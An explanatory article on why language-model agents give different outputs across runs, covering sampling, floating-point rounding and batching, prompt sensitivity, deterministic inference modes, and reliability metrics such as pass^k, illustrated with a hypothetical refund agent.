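# Why language model failures are hard to reproduce and fix, and why models drift in long tasks

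## How a language model produces an answer, and what it means to repeat a run

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of writing, and the training sets billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how likely each possible continuation is. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a database query or a payment function and reading the results before it continues. Companies now give agents whole tasks, such as issuing customer refunds or changing program code. An agent can complete the same kind of task many times and then fail at it even though nobody has changed anything. Such failures are often hard to reproduce and fix, and agents also tend to drift from the goal during long tasks.

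*trajectory-judge* (2026) simulates a small shop in which an agent receives a customer's email address and an order number. The agent has to verify who the customer is, check the refund policy for the item, confirm that the customer is eligible, and then either issue the refund or escalate the case. The refund tool checks that the order exists, that it has not already been refunded, and that the amount is positive and no larger than the order total. It does not check eligibility, so the model alone has to judge that.

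Suppose such an agent handles six similar requests, each for an item bought 33 days ago under a policy that allows refunds for 30 days. Five times it looks up the policy, finds the purchase too old and escalates. The sixth time it looks up the same policy, writes that the purchase falls within the refund window, and issues the refund, because no rule in the tool stops the payment. Nobody changed the code, the instructions or the model between requests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an airline agent approves a refund request on three attempts out of five and denies the identical request on the other two. Such an airline treats customers in the same circumstances differently and, according to the paper, may be legally liable for doing so.

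### Tokens, probabilities and the draw

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which in English range from a single character to a whole word. In OpenAI's developer documentation page *Advanced usage*, "ChatGPT is great!" is six tokens: "Chat", "G", "PT", " is", " great" and "!". On average a token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. Models differ in how they split text. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, the same text can take about 35 percent more tokens on Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models than on earlier ones.

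The model produces its answer one token at a time. At each step it takes all the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose the refund agent has written "The purchase falls" and only three tokens can follow, with scores of 3, 1 and 0 (a real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens). At temperature 1, softmax raises the number e to each score, which gives 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and divides each result by their total, 23.8. At temperature 0.5, it first divides the scores by 0.5, which makes them 6, 2 and 0 and widens the gap between the first token and the others.

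| Next token | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| outside | 3 | 84.4% | 98.0% |
| within | 1 | 11.4% | 1.8% |
| just | 0 | 4.2% | 0.2% |

The computer then samples a token, which means choosing one at random according to these probabilities. It generates a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number up to 0.844 selects "outside", one between 0.844 and 0.958 selects "within", and anything higher selects "just". If the number is 0.9, the agent writes "within". At temperature 0.5, the same number would have selected "outside", because the probability of "outside" rises to 0.98. Greedy decoding involves no random choice and always takes the token with the highest score. A temperature setting of zero stands for greedy decoding.

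The numbers come from a generator that computes a long, random-looking sequence from one starting value, the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence, which produces the same tokens if the probabilities are also the same.

If the outcome of the refund case depended only on this token, there would be about a 55 percent chance that the agent would handle five requests at temperature 1 without sampling "within". Five correct refunds in a row are therefore weak evidence that the sixth will be correct.

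Once the agent has written "within", the model computes every later probability from text that includes that word. The likely continuations are now "the 30-day window", then a sentence saying the customer is eligible, then a call to the refund tool. The model may still correct itself, for instance by writing a line later that 33 is more than 30, but the procedure never goes back to replace the token. In an example from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), a model asked who the British head of state is may reason "The current year is", and the monarch it names depends on whether it continues with 2021 or 2024. The paper's hypothesis is that most draws affect only the surface of a text, but that occasionally exchanging a single token for another probable one significantly changes the outcome.

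A whole sentence can commit an agent in the same way. In a retail case from *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), a customer wants refunds for two orders, each paid to the other order's payment method, but will accept the original methods if the shop does not allow the swap. The standard agent announces early on that it will try the swap, and from then on it ignores the customer's second choice. A version with an added control method keeps that choice open and refunds each order to its original payment method. The case gives an idea of how much an early commitment can affect later actions, but it compares two designs, so it cannot show how often chance alone produces such a commitment.

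### The agent loop

A chat answer may take a few hundred draws. An agent's work takes far more and mixes them with material from outside the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. It assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final message, which may come after hundreds of tool calls. Each new prompt begins with the previous one, word for word, so an unlucky sentence from the third step is still part of the input at the thirtieth.

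The user's request is a small part of that prompt. Before the request, Codex adds the definitions of the available tools, general instructions written for the particular model, a description of what the agent is allowed to do, any standing instructions from the user, and the current folder and command shell.

The prompt and output together have to fit into the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of one million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. When a conversation grows past a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened so far. The model has no access to anything the list omits. OpenAI warns developers that the model loses all knowledge of any message they remove from the input.

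A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the first input to the final result. Its trajectory is the recorded sequence of outputs, tool calls and observations.

### What has to stay the same

Strictly repeating a run means starting the same computation again from the same state. The weights, prompt, settings, and seed have to match, as do the hardware and software that serve the model, the results the tools return, and the state of the world that the tools act on.

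Researchers can keep several of these fixed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents, using a second language model to play the customer. In one task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can do only one of the two, she prefers whichever saves her more money. Under the shop's policy, exactly one final state of the database is correct, in which the bottle is returned and refunded to her credit card. The tools are Python functions that always do the same thing to the same database, and each run starts from the same customer instructions and records. The conversations still differ between runs because both models sample their messages.

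A developer who rents a model from a provider controls much less. OpenAI describes outputs from its chat interface as "non-deterministic by default". Developers could ask for more repeatable outputs by sending a seed with each request and checking the system fingerprint, a code that identifies the configuration behind the answer. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* explains that the fingerprint also changes when the company updates the numerical configuration of its servers, which may happen a few times a year. Even when the seed, parameters and fingerprint all match, OpenAI promises only that outputs will "mostly be identical". Microsoft's *Reproducible output* adds that longer outputs are generally less deterministic. OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed. In a post on the company's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer reports finding no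 seed parameter in the newer Responses interface. OpenAI has not confirmed the deprecation there, but losing the seed would matter for agents, since GPT-6 Astra can call tools only through that interface.

Developers are also losing control of temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove the temperature setting from requests unless they have switched off the model's reasoning, which GPT-6 Astra does not allow. Anthropic also tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to leave temperature out. Developers using these models therefore cannot choose greedy decoding. The loss is limited, since temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on Anthropic's earlier models, according to the company, and the arithmetic on a provider's servers can vary from one request to the next.

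The prompt can change without anyone noticing. Bolin reports that an early version of Codex listed tools from outside servers in an inconsistent order, so the same request could reach the model as different text. His team treated this as an efficiency problem, because a changed prompt prevents the reuse of earlier computation, but it also changed the model's input in a way no user would have seen. Replaying a stored conversation can change the input too. If a developer sends a Claude Fable 5.2 conversation from an account with no link to the original one, Anthropic's servers drop the model's recorded reasoning before the model receives the rest, and the request still succeeds.

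A run also depends on conditions outside the model, which can change with time or because of the run itself. An order that is 29 days old on Monday is 31 days old on Wednesday, and the correct decision changes with it. In the opening example, the shop has now paid the sixth refund, so a second attempt would get an error, because the refund tool returns one for any order it has already refunded. To repeat that run, the developer needs a copy of the database from before the payment.

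### Nondeterministic, random by design, unpredictable, unreliable

Being nondeterministic is different from being random by design, though people often confuse the two. A system is nondeterministic if it can give different outputs for the same model, settings and input. It is random by design if its makers deliberately included a random draw in the procedure, as they do with sampling. A model that samples with a fixed seed on one undisturbed machine is random by design but returns the same text every time. Greedy decoding involves no random draw, yet the output may still vary on a busy commercial server.

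A system is predictable to the extent that someone can tell in advance what it will do. A cryptographic hash function, which turns a file into a short string of characters, is completely deterministic, yet nobody can foresee the string without doing the computation. Nobody can foresee the result of a single coin toss either, but a thousand tosses will come out close to half heads. Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" more narrowly, to mean whether an agent can recognise when it is likely to fail, so that its users know when to check its work.

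A system is unreliable if it fails at its job more often than its users can accept, even if it has none of the other three properties. For example, a model that decodes greedily on a fixed machine might misread every 30-day refund policy as 60 days. It would wrongly pay out on every order between 31 and 60 days old, and anyone who had seen the mistake a couple of times could predict it. Researchers do not all use the term this way. Rabanser and colleagues separate reliability from capability and count repeatable behaviour as one part of reliability. On their measure of consistent outcomes, a task that an agent fails on every run therefore scores as high as one it always completes.

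Variation can also be harmless or intended. Rabanser and colleagues mention brainstorming tools, which would work poorly if they produced the same ideas each time. The refund agent may word its reply to the customer differently in every run, as long as it makes the same decision about the money.

### The ordinary debugging cycle

Programmers usually deal with a failure in four steps: they reproduce it, find its cause, patch it, and test for regressions, which are things that worked before the patch but fail after it. Suppose the shop used a conventional program instead of an agent, and someone had typed 60 instead of the policy's limit of 30 days. A programmer enters a 33-day-old order and sees the program pay. She steps through the code line by line until she finds the comparison with 60, and changes it to 30. Then she runs the test suite, which confirms that the program now rejects the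 33-day-old order and still pays for a 20-day-old one.

For an agent, a patch is a change to the prompt, the harness or the weights meant to remove one observed failure. The developer of the refund agent would run the sixth request again, watch it pay, find the instruction or part of the model responsible, change it, and check the other requests. Rabanser and colleagues compare two equally accurate models, one that fails on the same identifiable tasks in every run and one that fails on different tasks each time. They argue that only the first permits such "targeted debugging".

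The cycle rests on assumptions so familiar in conventional software that programmers rarely state them. It assumes that the same input will reproduce the failure, and that the failure has a cause in a particular place that someone can find. It also assumes that a change there will remove the failure without affecting other behaviour, and that a test that passes once after the change will pass again.

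## Why the same input, or nearly the same input, gives different outputs

Sampling accounts for much of the variation between runs. With greedy decoding, a model should return the same text for the same prompt every time, which would let a developer reproduce any failure. On commercial servers it often does not, because the way computers round numbers, combined with the way servers group customers' requests, slightly changes the model's token scores from one request to the next. Changing a few characters of the prompt can change the scores much more, even if the meaning stays the same.

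### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of digits and an exponent that places the decimal point. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates this with a three-digit format. The format can hold 1,230 and 23.4, but their exact sum, 1,253.4, needs five digits, so the computer rounds it to 1,250.

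Because of this rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. In the three-digit format, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from the left gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Ordinary computers have the same problem, with smaller rounding errors. In one test from the article, eight numbers that should add up to zero gave 102 different totals over 10,000 random orderings.

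Language models usually run in fairly coarse number formats. The common choice, BF16, uses 16 bits per number and keeps seven binary digits after the leading one. FP16 also uses 16 bits but keeps ten, and FP32 uses 32 bits and keeps 23. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders. The totals agree in FP32 but differ in the last digit in BF16. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.125 apart, so tokens with exact scores of 20.03 and 19.98 both round to 20 and tie.

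### From a busy server to a different text

A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch so that it can read the model's weights from memory once for all of them. The number of requests in a batch depends on how busy the server is.

The batch size affects the order in which numbers are added. Small programs called kernels do the arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU), which has many cores. When the batch is large, each core can take one request and add up all its numbers. When the batch is small, this would leave most cores idle, so the kernel splits a single sum between several cores and combines their partial results. A sum over 1,000 numbers might become four sums over 250 numbers each. The new grouping changes where rounding happens, so the scores come out slightly different.

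This usually has no effect. In the refund example, "outside" led "within" by 2 points, far more than rounding could make up. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that switching a small model from BF16 to FP16 typically moves a score by about 0.026. Greedy decoding therefore picks a different token only where the top two candidates have almost equal scores. Yuan and colleagues give an example from a model's answer. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another run, on a different server configuration, both had about 46.65 percent, with "have" just ahead. The gap in the first run corresponds to a score difference of 0.125, which is one BF16 step for scores between 16 and 32.

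Du and colleagues checked how typical this is by giving a small model 100 maths problems in both 16-bit formats on the same hardware. The two formats produced different texts for 59 of the problems. Where these texts split, the median gap between the two best scores was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases BF16 had produced an exact tie. The median gap was 5.9 at comparable positions in the texts that stayed the same.

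When one token changes, the rest of the text usually changes too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 chat requests one at a time and then again on a server receiving six requests per second. In most of the outputs they plotted, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but after it, most texts differed again almost at once.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. Later differences produced the remaining versions.

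The lab then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add up each request's numbers in the same order however many requests share the batch. All 1,000 texts came out identical. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the lab changed only how the kernels did their arithmetic. The new kernels slowed the server down. In a separate test, a smaller model needed 26 seconds for 1,000 short answers with the standard kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after the lab improved one kernel. The lab had not made much effort to optimise the new kernels.

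A server given exactly the same set of requests returns exactly the same outputs, but a single customer sees variation because the other customers' requests keep changing. Many engineers had instead blamed the way a GPU runs thousands of threads at once, believing that it adds their results in whatever order they finish. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, and the lab quotes their passage to disagree with it. The lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time, although many threads were running. Finishing order matters only if a kernel lets each core add to a shared total as soon as it is ready, and the computation that turns a prompt into scores normally contains no such step. The difference matters in practice because engineers can fix the order in which a kernel adds, but have little control over which thread finishes first. The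 lab's objection does not undermine the measurements by Yuan and colleagues, who varied the batch size and hardware directly.

How a server divides up a single request also matters. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads a 100-token prompt and then generates 50 tokens, which groups its sums differently from a model that reads all 150 tokens as a prompt. A developer who pastes a logged conversation back in to see what the agent does next may therefore get slightly different scores, even on an idle server.

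Rounding can also change the output of runs that sample with a fixed seed. In the refund example at temperature 1, any random number up to 0.844 selected "outside". If rounding lowers that boundary to 0.843, a draw of 0.8435 selects "within" instead. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which compares several models and GPU types, these shifts are negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

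### How often the answer changes

The text of an output can change without changing the answer. Xin and colleagues served the 1,319 school maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark at three levels of load: eight at a time, 64 at a time and all at once. They used greedy decoding and changed only the load. With Qwen3-30B, the text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33, or 2.5 percent of the total. With Llama 3.1 70B, the text changed on 484 and the answer on 16. Qwen's overall accuracy was nearly the same at the three loads (93.7, 93.9 and 94.0 percent), even though some answers had gone from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

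Yuan and colleagues found larger effects in reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. They tested four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation across the configurations of 9 percentage points in BF16, 6 in FP16 and zero in FP32. The length of its answers to the same problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. Two models without long reasoning varied in accuracy by less than 2 points.

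The standard deviation of 9 points amounts to about three problems, because the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1 point, even though more than 90 percent of its texts differed somewhere, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. All four models were small, with 7 or 8 billion weights. The paper's tests did not include any model above 70 billion, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on the leading commercial models because they cannot control the batch size or the number format.

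Du and colleagues report that switching from BF16 to FP16 changed between 49 and 100 percent of output texts, depending on the model and task. The effect on correctness also depended on the task. With Qwen2.5-3B, the answers to 19 percent of GSM8K problems changed from correct to incorrect or vice versa. When the same model wrote short programs, only 26 percent of the texts matched exactly, but 98 percent of the programs had the same test result in both formats. Programs can use different variable names and still do the same thing, but an arithmetic slip usually changes the final number.

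### Deterministic modes and what they cost

Engineers adopted batch-invariant kernels quickly. vLLM and SGLang, the two open-source engines that Xin and colleagues tested, both now offer a deterministic mode. vLLM's mode is still in beta and users have to switch it on, according to its *Batch Invariance* page. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar option, also off by default, that gives repeatable text even with random sampling if each request includes a seed.

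Both modes still fail to give repeatable output in some cases. When Xin and colleagues tested SGLang's mode with seeds, the sampled text changed whenever another request in the batch used greedy decoding or a different sampling method. Batch-invariant kernels remove the effect of batch size, but splitting the model across more GPUs still changes the order of the sums (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025, *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*).

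The other obstacle is speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent and recommends deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. A commercial provider might hesitate to use it because one request that needs a deterministic answer can force its whole batch onto the slower kernels. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server produced 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests, but 415 when one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer.

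Newer methods add much less overhead. Gond and colleagues let the server generate text at full speed. The server then rechecks the text in small blocks with a fixed order of sums, and goes back only where a token differs. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels already add in a fixed order, and that results vary because the engine picks different kernels for different batch sizes. Their system, Detent, fixes that choice in advance. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard engines, whereas the engines' own deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

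None of this yet helps developers who use hosted models, since hosted services don't guarantee deterministic output, according to *GYROval* (2026). Developers who set the temperature to zero to get greedy decoding may not even get that. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, used a temperature of zero on every call. OpenAI rejects that setting for its reasoning models, but the same request succeeded through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and the setting had no effect. DeepSeek's reasoning model also accepts the setting and ignores it.

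### Changes that keep the meaning

Rounding can change the model's choice only when the top scores are almost equal. A change in the prompt gives the model different tokens to work from, which can alter every score by much more. The change may be as small as a typo, an extra space or a list of tools in a different order, like the one Bolin's team found in Codex.

Early studies found that a prompt's format or wording could greatly affect a model's score. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews several of these studies, including two from 2024. In one, by Sclar and colleagues, accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between two formats with the same meaning. In the other, by Cao and colleagues, Llama 2 70B scored 45 points lower with the worst wording than with the best. These models were much weaker than today's, and part of the effect came from the scoring.

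Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, examined how answers are scored. They put questions from six benchmarks to seven models, using 12 prompt templates that differed in wording and option labels. Many earlier studies had accepted only one exact form of answer, or had compared the probabilities of the option letters without reading what the model wrote, so a correct answer in an unexpected form counted as wrong. With this kind of scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

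The paper concludes that sensitivity to the prompt may be more a fault of evaluation than of the models. Its results support this for average accuracy but are less reassuring about individual questions. People checked 50 questions from each benchmark, and the result was the same under all 12 templates for 73 percent of them, ranging from 52 percent on graduate-level science to 88 percent on short factual questions. For the other 27 percent, whether the model was right depended on the template. As with server load, changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right largely cancelled out in the average.

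*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of changes on stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025. The changes were typos and stray spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, extra context such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and paraphrases written by a language model. A language model and three human experts checked samples of the altered questions, and 99.8 percent of those they judged still contained all the crucial information. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

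| Model | Typos, spacing and other changes to words | Padding | Extra context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases did little harm to most models, which fits the findings of Hua and colleagues. They may even make a question easier, since a language model writing a paraphrase tends to use standard language. Typos and odd spacing hurt every model, including the strongest. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the table probably understates how well it can handle these changes. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy but only reduced the average loss due to changes to words from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

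Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of a model's uneven performance comes from the prompt. They record each result as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and split the variance of the results into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Suppose a model is given four versions of each of two questions. It answers all four versions of the first question correctly and two versions of the second. Its accuracy is therefore 0.75, and the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The variance is 0 within the first question and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 within the second, so the average variance within a question is 0.125. Differences between versions of the same question therefore account for 0.125 / 0.1875, or two thirds, of the total variance.

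By this measure, the prompt accounts for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because each version was run only once, so some of the changes attributed to the prompt may come from sampling or rounding.

Multiple-choice questions are also very different from an agent's work, but real customers do make typos and phrase things in their own way. Rabanser and colleagues define a reliable agent partly as one that does the same thing whether a customer writes "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan".

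### A replayable system and a reliable one

Making a model deterministic, so that rounding and batching no longer make runs differ, solves some problems. A developer can replay a failed run exactly, as often as necessary, and change one thing at a time, knowing that any difference comes from that change. An auditor can rerun a logged request to check that the provider served the model it claims to. Engineers who test large systems can tell a new bug from chance variation.

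Using the same arithmetic throughout also helps training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Usually one engine generates the attempts and another recomputes their probabilities, with slightly different rounding. In one experiment by Xin and colleagues with the standard engine, this mismatch made a small model's average reward fall from 0.73 to 0.44 within about 200 steps. When both calculations used the same arithmetic, training stayed stable and the reward reached 0.84. Thinking Machines Lab saw a similar collapse and found that a statistical correction for the mismatch also prevented it. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) reports that the mismatch also makes it hard to debug new training methods and changes to an agent's harness. Its method removed most of the mismatch but took 25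 percent more time.

But determinism does not make a model more accurate. In the GSM8K test, SGLang's deterministic mode returned the same text for every problem at every load. With Qwen3-30B, it got the same 84 problems wrong each time, and its accuracy of 93.6 percent was about the same as the standard engine's.

Greedy decoding can help or hurt, depending on which token is ahead. In the refund example, "outside" had a probability of 84 percent, so always taking the most likely token would have prevented the unlucky payment. If "within" had been ahead by 51 percent to 49, sampling would have made the mistake about half the time and greedy decoding every time. Miller, whom *GYROval* quotes, warns evaluators about this risk, saying that a lower temperature may reduce the variation in a model's results only "by injecting bias into the estimator". A fixed seed has a similar drawback, because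 it can repeat an unlucky draw on every run.

Determinism also guarantees the same output only when the input is exactly the same. Hua and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, and Romanou and colleagues ran Claude at temperature zero, yet both found questions that a model answered correctly in one form and incorrectly in another. A deterministic server would not have removed this sensitivity, because each form of a question is a different input and can get a different answer.

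An agent rarely receives the same input twice. The six customers in the opening example had different names, order numbers and ways of describing their problem. On a deterministic server, the developer could rerun the sixth request and watch the agent make the same wrong payment every time, which would help her start finding the cause. She still would not know what the agent will do when a seventh customer asks for the same thing in different words.

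## Measuring whether a model succeeds every time

Nobody can predict what the refund agent will do for the seventh customer, but a developer can run it on the same tasks many times and count how often it succeeds. Most published scores are averages over all tasks, so they don't show whether an agent fails at the same tasks every time.

### Three ways to count successes

Let p be the chance that an agent succeeds at a particular task in one run. If the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the next, then for that task:

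pass@1 = p

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all of them do. A benchmark averages each figure over its tasks. Pass@k suits work that is easy to check. For example, a programmer with good tests can let a model write a function ten times and keep a version that passes. Pass^k matters more to a shop that uses a model to serve customers, because it gets one attempt per customer and needs every attempt to succeed.

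The developer does not know p and has to estimate these figures from n runs, of which c succeed. Replacing p with c/n works for pass@1, but (c/n)^k overestimates pass^k on average. Yao and colleagues give formulas that are correct on average:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the first formula gives the share of groups of k runs that contain only successes. Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Of the 120 possible groups of three runs, 56 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.47. Cubing 0.8 would give 0.51. The estimate of pass@3 is 1, because only two runs failed and every group of three therefore includes at least one success. The true value must be slightly lower for any agent that sometimes fails, which shows that these estimates are rough when n is small.

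### Two agents with the same score

Agent A has a 90 percent chance of success on every task. Agent B always solves the same 90 percent of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 | more than 0.999 | 0.90 |
| pass^8 | 0.43 | 0.90 |

If B fails, the developer can reproduce the failure by running the task again, and she can send that kind of task to a human until she has fixed the problem. If A fails, the next run will probably succeed, and she would need 22 runs to have a 90 percent chance of seeing the failure again. She can't safely leave any kind of task to A, although A can succeed at every kind. Retrying helps A if someone can recognise a correct result, but it doesn't help B. The share of an agent's error that changes between runs, called error-incoherence, is high for A and zero for B.

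Real agents fall between these two. For a given pass@1, pass^k is lowest when every task has the same chance of success, as with A, and highest when each task always succeeds or always fails, as with B. Comparing a published pass^k with these limits suggests whether a model is more like A or B.

### Why a few successes prove little

Five successes in a row are weak evidence that an agent is reliable, as the refund case showed. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time has a 59 percent chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.9^5), and one that succeeds 70 percent of the time still has a 17 percent chance.

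Suppose an agent has completed 20 runs without a failure. To find how high its failure rate q could still be, a statistician looks for the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − q)^20 = 0.05, so q = 0.14

If an agent succeeds in all 20 test runs, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less than about 14 percent of the time. If it fails one of the 20 runs, that limit rises to about 22 percent.

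By the rule of three, if an agent completes n runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − q is close to −q when the failure rate q is small. For 20 runs the rule gives 15 percent, slightly above the exact figure. Showing that an agent fails less than 1 percent of the time takes about 300 runs without a failure, and the same arithmetic applies to confirming that a patch has worked.

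For some uses, even 300 runs would be far too few. In *New Paper*, a blog post about their reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an agent doing high-stakes work on its own would need to be 99.9 to 99.999 percent accurate before they would stop worrying about how it fails. By the rule of three, showing this would take between 3,000 and 300,000 runs without a failure.

The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the work the agent will do later. Twenty successful runs of one refund request provide evidence only about that request. Agent B would pass this test on nine tasks out of ten, and the developer would learn nothing about the tenth from those runs.

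### τ-bench and the origin of pass^k

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark in which a second model plays the customer. The benchmark had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models tested, had a pass@1 of 61 percent on the retail tasks and 35 percent on the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25 percent.

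If GPT-4o had been equally likely to succeed at every retail task, its pass^8 would have been about 2 percent. If it had always succeeded or always failed at each task, the figure would have been 61 percent. It therefore handled some tasks reliably, but much of its average came from tasks it solved on only some runs.

The agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1. Much of the variation therefore came from what the customer said, and pass^8 partly measured whether the agent could handle different conversations about the same request. This is closer to what a shop needs than a test that repeats an identical prompt. The models tested are now more than two years old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

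### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University investigated whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more accurate. They found four recurring concerns in how engineers assess safety in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing. A consistent system behaves the same way each time, and a robust one keeps working when conditions change. A predictable system, in their narrow sense, can identify when it is likely to fail, and a safe one does limited harm when it fails. The team turned these concerns into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

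Four of the metrics measure consistency. Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one result differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. The airline agent that approved the same refund on three attempts out of five would score 0.04. An early version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task whose runs did not all agree. Four readers noticed the mistake, as Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, explains.

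Two metrics compare the actions in different runs. One compares how often the agent used each type of action, and the other compares the order. Suppose the refund agent looks up the customer, reads the policy, opens the order and issues a refund. In a second run it takes the same actions but reads the policy before looking up the customer. The first metric gives 1 because the actions are the same. The second counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. Here the order score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

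The fourth metric, resource consistency, measures how much cost, time and the number of calls vary between runs. The score is e^(−x), where x is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean across the three quantities. If each standard deviation is 20 percent of its mean, the score is 0.82.

To measure robustness, the team divided an agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its normal accuracy. The altered conditions were tool faults (injected with a probability of 20 percent), changes to data formats, and reworded instructions. To measure predictability, they had each agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task and compared the ratings with the results. To measure safety, they used a language model to judge how often agents broke rules and how serious the consequences were. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, but leaves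 out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, which involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks. Each agent ran every task five times, at temperature zero if the model allowed it. The team notes that this setting may make agents look more reliable than they would be at higher temperatures, which sometimes give the best accuracy.

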